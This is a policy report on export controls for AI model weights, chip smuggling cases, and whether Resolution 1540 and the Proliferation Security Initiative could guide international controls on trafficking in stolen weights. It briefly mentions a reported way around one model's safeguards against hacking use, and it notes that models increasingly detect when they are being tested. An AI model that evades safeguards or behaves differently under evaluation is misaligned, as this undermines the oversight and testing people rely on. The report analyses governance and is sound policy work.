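In the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department created what the law firm Steptoe calls the first export controls on model weights. They were part of a larger regulation on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added entry 4E091 to the US control list for the weights of certain advanced closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private).

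The entry covered a model only if its training had taken at least 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Later training counted towards the total. Doing this many operations would take 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about five months. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the Bureau did not think any existing model met the definition, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

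There were three exemptions:

- Weights that somebody had already published.
- Closed models built on published ones, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.
- Closed models that had taken less training than the largest published model.

Under the third exemption, the control would cover fewer models whenever anyone released a larger open one. A Chinese company could have exempted an American competitor's weights from the licence requirement by publishing a larger model of its own. The exemption was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one a weapons programme can download. But the number of training operations is a crude measure of a model's capability, and a closed model could have been more dangerous than a published one that took more computing to train.

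Weights that the entry covered needed a licence for export to any country. Officials would normally refuse a licence, except for exports to a short list of close allies. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology, which in practice meant most advanced chips. It set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. These conditions were the rule's most direct protection against theft, which a licence requirement alone does not prevent.

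The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies that if they helped a foreign customer train a controlled model, there was a substantial risk that the weights, "due to their digital nature", would leave the country without a licence. It told these companies to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. Exporters of machinery have to ask similar questions, but cloud companies have less information because they have no delivery address to check.

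### Withdrawn, but still on the books

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

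But the department did not delete the text, so for about eighteen months the United States had a control on model weights that nobody enforced. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that had examined the Initiative, later decided that a blanket refusal to enforce a regulation can count as a rule that an agency must submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking whether their weights fell under the old entry, because it was still legally in effect.

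### A letter to one company

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about its newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would need a licence to export them "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

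The letter gave no detailed reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against use in hacking. It called the weakness narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. The government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans.

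A second letter on 26 June let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the end of the controls four days later. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. In July, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

The June letter was similar in form to the official warning that can trigger a catch-all control. Its two legal grounds were a provision that allows such warnings when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service, and a statute on interim controls for emerging technologies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds as unprecedented, because the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries,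 such as China and Russia.

The firm also objects that the Bureau said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought the Bureau lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

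Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights in such cases never leave American territory. These objections would be much weaker if a company sent the weights themselves abroad. The episode suggests that the US government can restrict a particular model within hours, whether or not the control list covers it. But the government has to know who holds the weights, and the holder has to obey. Anthropic complied the same evening, which a trafficker would not do.

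### What replaced the rule

The old control formally ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The provisions it removed included the entry for model weights and the related rule on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Bureau's document did not replace them with another control on weights.

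The new regulation instead restricts computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country that it knows will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. A data centre that takes on such customers later must apply for a licence itself. Exporters must obtain information about how the centre checks its customers. If the centre refuses to provide it, the Bureau will presume the exporter knows that the centre will serve such customers.

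The rule covers models only indirectly. Holland & Knight reads it as applying to a data centre whose customer, from another country, trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The chips would need a licence because of the model's destination, but a developer that sent the same weights to China from its own computers would not need one under this rule.

The legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. The Bureau now says that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023. The regulation is interim, with public comments due by 19 January 2027, so its terms may change.

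### Would a catch-all apply?

With 4E091 gone, the weights of an American closed model are unlisted, but the export regulations may still cover them. Under the American catch-all control, a developer that knowingly sold its weights to a foreign nuclear weapons programme would almost certainly need a licence.

A defence lawyer could argue that weights are not an "item". The regulations cover goods, software and technology, and they define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. A general-purpose model can help with both a centrifuge and a tax return, so it is hard to call it required for either. Mayer Brown raises this problem about the June letter, which did not specify what the Anthropic models were required for. I think a court would probably still find that the regulations apply, because weights are an essential part of a working program and the Bureau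 listed them as technology in 2025. If the court did not, prosecutors could use the separate rule against Americans knowingly supporting foreign weapons programmes, which applies even if no item is exported.

If weights do count as an item, American law in late 2026 treats the various routes roughly as follows.

| How the weights spread | Position under US export law |
|---|---|
| Theft | Sending the file abroad may be an export offence as well as theft, but the developer has made no export and has no licence to apply for |
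| Transfer by someone with lawful access | A licence is necessary if that person knows of a weapons use, or if the buyer is in a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran or North Korea |
| Hosting abroad with permission | Usually no licence, unless the government has warned the company or the destination or customer is under restrictions |
| Open publication | No licence, because published technology and software are generally outside the regulations |

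The position in the European Union is similar. Neither the EU's control list nor the international lists it is based on have an entry for model weights. But the EU's catch-all and its rule on electronic transfers cover software and technology, so a French developer that knew its weights were intended for a nuclear weapons programme would have to notify the authorities.

EU law deals with theft separately, through the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the Act's threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. The cybersecurity duty seems more useful against theft than an export licence, since it applies before a model is stolen.

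The catch-all rules leave a large gap even for deliberate sales, because they apply only to weapons or military purposes. A criminal gang seeking a model for fraud or extortion would normally fall outside them. A weapons programme can also avoid the rules by using a published model. According to the Mondaq article on American and Chinese models, US government evaluators in May 2026 put one leading Chinese open model about eight months behind the best American systems, and in July they judged another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If the lag stays that short, withholding closed weights delays a patient buyer by less than a year. That delay could still matter a great deal if a dangerous new ability emerges during it.

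### Smuggled chips

Smuggling the chips that train and run AI models is the nearest physical counterpart to trafficking in weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips to uranium and recommends that states know where the advanced ones are. For weights, it recommends tighter information security, much as for other secrets. Treating the two differently makes sense because an inspector can count chips but cannot tell how many copies of a file exist.

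The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then quickly rose among the top importers. Much of that trade seems to have been for data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, an arrangement that looked legal at the time. Some chips went on to China illegally, as prosecutors have alleged in several recent cases.

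In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, rather than illegal export, for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The transactions came to about $390 million. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said he did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore has said that it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls.

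That November the US Justice Department charged four people over shipments from the United States to China through Malaysia and Thailand. It said that 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips had reached China and that investigators had stopped two later shipments. The buyer of record was a Florida company that had a real-estate name but had never dealt in property. The quantity was tiny by industry standards, but 400 A100s have enough memory to run at least a dozen copies of a one-terabyte model.

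The largest case came in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. The prosecutors alleged that servers assembled in the United States had gone to Taiwan, then to a company in South-East Asia, and then to China. That company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, though some may not have reached China. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

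These routes look a lot like the Khan network's, with a plausible buyer in a third country and a false account of the end user. Ansari notes that chip controls depend on someone detecting diversion through third countries but do not provide a way to do it. The investigators had invoices, warehouses and bank transfers to follow, whereas someone who passed on a set of weights might leave only computer logs.

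Governments have responded with prosecutions and more licensing. Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for American AI chips in July 2025. Because of the risk of diversion, an American regulation of November 2026 requires licences for such chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, according to Holland & Knight, except in transactions among approved organisations. The new requirements therefore cover both Malaysia and Dubai, the route by which the Khan network sent the centrifuge parts on the BBC China.

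At the same time, Washington has relaxed the ban that made smuggling profitable. Since January, officials have considered some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions, published in the Federal Register, include a cap on sales to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States and a requirement that buyers screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

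Chip controls limit what a holder of stolen weights can do, but they work much better against training than against running a finished model. The November rule on data centres applies above 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100 chips. A server with eight H200s, enough to run one copy of a model like Kimi K2, has about 1% of that.

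## Could Resolution 1540 and the Initiative serve as models for controlling AI weight trafficking?

Export licensing does little to stop someone who steals AI weights, and chip controls barely affect a buyer who needs only one server. Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative dealt with a similar problem: private sellers worked through whichever countries had the weakest rules. But both measures rely on features of the nuclear trade that the trade in weights may not share.

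Nuclear goods are physical and scarce, so an inspector can find and count them. Most governments had promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons long before the Security Council acted against private traffickers. Few organisations have a legitimate reason to own enriched uranium or the centrifuges used to produce it.

Weights come closest to meeting the last of these conditions, since only a handful of companies hold the most advanced closed models. They clearly fail the first, because a thief takes a copy and nothing goes missing. There is also no treaty on who may hold a model, and companies lawfully publish weights for anyone to download.

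Most proposals for governing AI draw on the NPT and the IAEA rather than on Resolution 1540 or the Initiative. The comparison of individual duties in the table and the next three sub-sections is therefore this report's own inference, except where it cites a source.

| Element | What it relies on in the nuclear case | Does this hold for weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to criminalise | Broad agreement that private groups must not have the weapons | Yes for theft; no for possession or publication |
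| Duty to secure | A few known sites that can measure what they hold | Mostly, for closed models; but a stolen copy leaves no gap in the stock |
| Catch-all licensing | An exporter who knows the buyer and will apply for a licence | For authorised sales and hosting only |
| Transshipment control | Cargo that waits in a port with papers | Barely; an encrypted file has no description and moves on within hours |
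| Assistance to weaker states | Traffickers who look for gaps in the law | Yes, though the states need different help |
| Reports to a committee | Laws that outsiders can read and compare | Yes for laws; much less for company security |
| Tip-sharing | Time to act before the cargo moves on | Yes, if the tip comes early |
| Interdiction | One object in one place | Only until a second copy exists |

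### Theft and security

Breaking into a company's computers is already a crime in most countries. A duty like the one in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 would be most useful for covering other people involved in the trade, such as a broker who finds a buyer or a customer who knowingly accepts stolen weights. Governments wouldn't have to agree on which models are dangerous, because dealing in stolen files is wrong whatever the model can do. They could start from the UN Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

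It is uncertain how well such a law would deter people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) informally estimates that a credible ban on advanced AI research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it concerns researchers with careers to lose. Professional smugglers would probably be harder to deter, and so might insiders who believe that everyone should have access to the technology, a group Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

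The duty to secure dangerous items, in paragraph 3 of the resolution, carries over to AI weights much better, because a government with one or two leading developers on its territory knows whom to regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders. Companies may have improved since, but Scher still thought in June 2026 that their security was unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

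Hendrycks and colleagues would aim lower than that standard, for security good enough to stop terrorists and insiders, the kind of non-state actors that Resolution 1540 covers. They think the higher standard would take years to reach and would drive away foreign staff, noting that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

The accounting part of the duty needs a different method. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but an AI developer has to record who opened a file and how much data left its computers. It can also limit how fast data leaves, which Anthropic said in 2025 it had begun to do. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to send, which gives security staff a fair chance of noticing.

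### Licences and stopovers

A catch-all control works on people willing to apply for a licence, so it would not stop a thief. A developer that wants to store its weights in a foreign data centre would apply, and officials could insist on good security there, as the American rule of January 2025 did before the government abandoned it.

A shared international control-list entry for weights would at least stop developers from moving to the country with the loosest rules. Scher considers "intrusion software" the closest precedent. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that agrees lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, added it in 2013. The precedent is discouraging because security researchers objected that the wording could cover tools they used to find and fix flaws, and the United States put its version into force only in 2022. Weights would be even harder to define,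 since the same file can help with both an attack and the defence against it.

Transshipment controls are the least applicable to AI weights. A company that rents out servers knows who is paying and how much data they store, but not what an encrypted file contains. The amount of data wouldn't identify model weights either, because a terabyte is ordinary for a film studio or a hospital. Governments could require hosting companies to check their customers' identities, but Ansari, discussing similar checks for AI computing, points out that a customer can spread the work over several providers.

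### Cooperation between governments

Weak states could matter as much as they did in the Khan case, because a trafficker can rent a server almost anywhere. Few of these states have an advanced AI developer to supervise, so they would need more help with tracing payments and preserving computer records than with licensing. Rival powers might also help one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure weapons material in the former Soviet Union, and argue that Washington should likewise urge China to safeguard its AI chips.

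Reports to a committee would show which countries had laws against trafficking in weights. They would include much less about security at the companies, because a detailed account of a developer's defences would help thieves. The 1540 Committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Under the same restriction, an AI committee's experts could not ask a government why its hosting companies kept ignoring warnings.

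Tip-sharing is probably the most useful practice to copy from the Initiative. A few governments that trust one another can begin without a common definition of a dangerous model. They would have to include companies, though, since a developer or a hosting company can act much faster than the police. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that security agencies know a lot about hackers' methods but seldom tell private firms.

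Enforcement would also need a source of tips. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways to find secret AI projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward might also persuade a broker's accomplice to talk.

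Interdiction is easier online in one respect, because a host can usually suspend a customer under its own terms of service, without permission from a flag state. But deleting a file leaves every other copy intact, so unlike seizing a container, it may not keep the goods from the buyer. Governments could not pick out a stolen model in internet traffic without weakening encryption for everyone. Scher warns that even well-meant monitoring of AI could end up aiding political repression.

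### One stolen file, three countries

Suppose an engineer at an American AI developer agrees to sell a terabyte of secret model weights to a broker. The broker's customer is a private group that wants help designing a pathogen and owns one server powerful enough to run the model. The engineer sends the encrypted file to a rented server in the Netherlands. The broker copies it to Malaysia and then to a country with no export control law, where the customer collects it.

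Before the transfer, the duty to secure the weights would help most. If nobody can copy them without a colleague's approval, the engineer needs an accomplice. A speed limit on outgoing data would give security staff days rather than hours to notice the first transfer. The engineer might carry the file out on a portable drive instead, so the developer would have to control those too. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a developer could announce that it had hidden a backdoor in its weights. Even if the announcement was a bluff, the customer could never be sure the weights were safe to run.

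A law against brokering stolen weights would also help at this stage, because police could investigate the broker, or pose as a seller, before anyone had stolen anything.

Once the file is moving, there is very little time to intercept it. Over a one-gigabit connection, the three transfers take less than seven hours, and the broker could shorten this considerably by forwarding pieces as they arrive. A ship-boarding agreement typically gives the flag state two hours to answer a single request. The Dutch and Malaysian hosts would see only a paying customer with encrypted data. Both countries' catch-all rules might apply to a broker who knew about the pathogen, but the broker would be very unlikely to report the transfer.

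Only a quick warning could interrupt the transfer. If the developer's alarm went off within the first hour and American officials knew whom to call, the Dutch host could close the account before a complete copy got out. An incomplete file would probably be little use. A few hours later, officials would also need help from Malaysia and the third country, and a full copy might already be in each.

After the transfer, investigators would depend on the hosts' records and the broker's payments. The United States and the Netherlands belong to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Its members must be able to order companies to preserve data quickly and must keep a contact point open at all hours. The third country might not belong to any such treaty, and its law might not criminalise receiving stolen weights. A duty on every state to criminalise trafficking would help most here,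 because the customer could not avoid arrest just by choosing a country without such a law.

But an arrest would achieve less than the seizure at Taranto did. Police could take the customer's server without ever knowing whether another copy existed, and the broker could sell the same file again.

Someone who bought stolen model weights to make a pathogen would still need DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Resolution 1540 already requires controls on biological materials, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that DNA synthesis companies screen their customers. If the developer reported the theft promptly, those companies could watch for suspicious orders. A gang that wanted the model for hacking would not need these supplies, so the controls would not affect it.

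### What the proposals borrow

Hendrycks and colleagues go beyond trafficking and propose an international agreement, drawing on the Biological Weapons Convention, not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They argue that publishing weights that could help to make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could use the weights and nobody could undo the release. The agreement would address publication, the largest channel by which weights spread, which laws against theft and smuggling do not cover.

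Belfield's scheme relies on controlling access to chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor national rules for the most advanced AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, only countries that met its standards could import the best chips. This would give governments a strong reason to comply, which Resolution 1540 does not.

The scheme also benefits from a concentrated industry. According to Belfield, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge concentrations of chips.

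The nuclear record gives some support for inspections. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest system for verifying each type of nuclear treaty. A weaker system, which concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Inspectors now rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to look for secret sites. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, states could verify compliance with rules on training models with thousands of specialised chips. He limits the argument to that activity, so it has little bearing on a finished model on a single server.

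Scher works at an institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on which he is also lead author, would control chips and restrict research. His later paper lists 28 ways to support the research restrictions. One is to stop the spread of weights that could automate AI research, which he calls a second line of defence, the first being not to develop such models at all.

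Scher also suggests that chips could be made to run only models on an approved list, which would directly hinder the use of stolen weights. But this would work only on chips that the authorities monitored, and he admits that the nearest precedent, software that blocks the copying of films and music, has a poor record. The customer's server in the hypothetical case is roughly equivalent to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

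Much of the technology for building controls into chips isn't ready. Ansari cites an estimate that the controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. He finds that the tools most needed for an international treaty, such as a tamper-proof meter on each chip, are the least mature.

The proposals that most closely resemble nuclear controls would therefore do more to stop someone from training a dangerous new model than from running a stolen one.

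### Is the nuclear comparison wrong from the start?

The most obvious difference is that powerful AI models, unlike enriched uranium, can be published online for anyone to download and run on their own computers. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that authorities can then no longer detect misuse or check what a model is for, so an approach based on nuclear safeguards is "no longer sufficient".

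The best reply is that governments have long restricted nuclear information as well as nuclear material. Scher points out that American law classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default, whoever produces it. But in 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A rule on publishing weights would have the same weakness, because it would have to prevent the first release in every country with a capable developer.

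A related objection is that controls on closed models gain little time, because the best open models are only months behind. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution, but they want to use the delay to protect critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. A few months are enough to fix many software flaws but not to prepare a country for a new pathogen. Unless governments also agree on what developers may publish, better security mainly helps against hacking and other threats that defenders can address quickly.

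Deciding which models a control should cover is also hard. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20%, which a laboratory can measure. Training computation is a much rougher guide. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024), developing a given dangerous ability takes less hardware each year, so chip controls must keep widening to block the same ability. Testing models directly is also difficult because, according to Scher, nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

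Belfield answers that a computing threshold need only identify models for closer examination. Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments test the models, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. Together, these suggestions are workable for a duty to secure weights, because a developer whose harmless model is included by mistake would have to do little more than add some security. A criminal ban on publication would have to define the models it covers much more clearly, since a mistake could send a researcher to prison.

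Many governments would also see such controls as a way for the leading countries to stay ahead. Critics of the NPT have long said the same of the five states it allows to have nuclear weapons. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Security Council in September 2025 that progress in AI was too concentrated among a few companies and countries, according to Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025). Belfield's scheme would increase the power of the countries that make chips, at least at first.

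He tries to meet this concern by having his agency also promote research and share the benefits of AI. The drafters of Resolution 1540 faced the same complaint. Its preamble, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, affirms that preventing proliferation "should not hamper international cooperation" for peaceful purposes, but this wording does not oblige anyone to share anything.

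The complaint applies much more strongly to a ban on publishing weights than to a law against selling stolen ones. A publication ban would take free models away from countries that cannot afford to train their own, but those countries have no right to stolen weights.

### Could the Council stretch Resolution 1540 to cover AI?

The resolution already covers some misuse of AI, because the ban in paragraph 2 on helping non-state actors to make weapons has no exception for help that comes as software. The broker in the hypothetical case would probably be guilty under a properly drafted national law if he knew what the customer wanted. (A broker who thought the customer wanted to commit fraud would not be.)

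A broader reading would treat the weights themselves as "related materials", a term that can include technology on a national control list. When the American list had an entry for weights, a lawyer could have argued that the most advanced closed models qualified. That argument lost its main support when the United States removed the entry. Even before then, it was unclear whether one country's list could create duties for another.

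Neither reading would make trafficking in AI weights an offence in itself. To do that, the Council would have to broaden the resolution or adopt a new one. Some arms control researchers have called for the Council to address AI's effects on the spread of weapons.

For now, even discussion in the 1540 Committee is contentious. In March 2026 Russia objected to bringing new technologies into the Committee's work, which is enough to block the subject under the consensus rule. But Russia voted for Resolution 2325 in 2016, in which the Council asked the Committee to take note of how non-state actors might exploit rapid advances in science and technology. Discussing how AI could help someone build a biological weapon seems to fall within that request, though regulating AI models in general does not.

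UN officials have taken up the subject outside the Committee. *1540 TechHorizon Launched*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes a project that began in London on 18 September 2025. The University of Warwick convenes it, with UNODA as a partner. The project brings together British specialists in AI, export controls and weapons risks to study how new technology could threaten or support the resolution's implementation. According to UNODA, participants at a symposium in June 2026 discussed AI and intangible technology transfer, and authors presented proposals for a planned publication. The fourth issue of *The 1540 Compass*, a journal from the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI), deals with similar questions.

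UNODA is also looking for money to develop an AI tool that would help national authorities identify controlled goods, which might be useful to countries with few specialists. But the tool would apply AI to the resolution's existing work, and neither it nor the Warwick project would give any state a new duty concerning AI weights.

A separate resolution on AI looks unlikely soon. The Stimson Center's article on the Council and AI describes a recent statement by four countries that makes it possible to discuss the subject there "without staking any governance claims". In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but neither can bind governments. A binding resolution could pass only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it, and their companies develop most of the leading models and would bear most of the cost.

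An arrangement like the Initiative would be easier to start, because it would need neither a treaty nor a Council vote. The United States and a few countries with large data centres could agree to criminalise trafficking in stolen weights, name contacts available at any hour, and warn one another's companies of thefts. China's absence would matter less for protecting American weights than for controlling publication, since Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models. But a broker who knew which countries had joined could rent servers in one that had not.
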